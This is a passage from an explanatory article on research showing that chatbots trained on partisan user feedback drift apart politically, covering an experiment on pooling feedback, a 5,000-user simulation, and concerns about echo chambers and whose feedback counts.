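A company could prevent much of this by pooling feedback. In a smaller test with one run per condition, the researchers replaced increasing shares of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole population. The copies differed on 31.9% of questions with separate feedback, 16.9% when half was pooled, and 3.8% when all of it was.

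To see how the steps might interact over time, the researchers simulated 5,000 users and four models that were nearly alike at the start. Users favoured the model closest to their politics, and each model moved towards the average view of its users. Small initial differences grew, and the models largely kept their original political order. The growth almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback between models. It also depended on how sensitive users were to political differences and how strongly the models responded to feedback. Plausible values for these two factors, based on the two experiments, included some that made the differences grow and some that did not.

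Nobody has tested whether people would notice the differences that feedback creates and choose their chatbot accordingly, so the full cycle has been shown only in the simulation. Törnberg and colleagues suggest having people choose between their two trained copies without knowing which is which.

Pooling everyone's feedback would keep rival models from drifting apart, but it would also bring users closer to the lock-in model, where one AI learns from everybody and repeats the result to everybody. Personalised answers wouldn't necessarily solve this. Qiu and colleagues argue that they only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Someone would also have to decide whose feedback counts and how much, which raises the problem of representation again.
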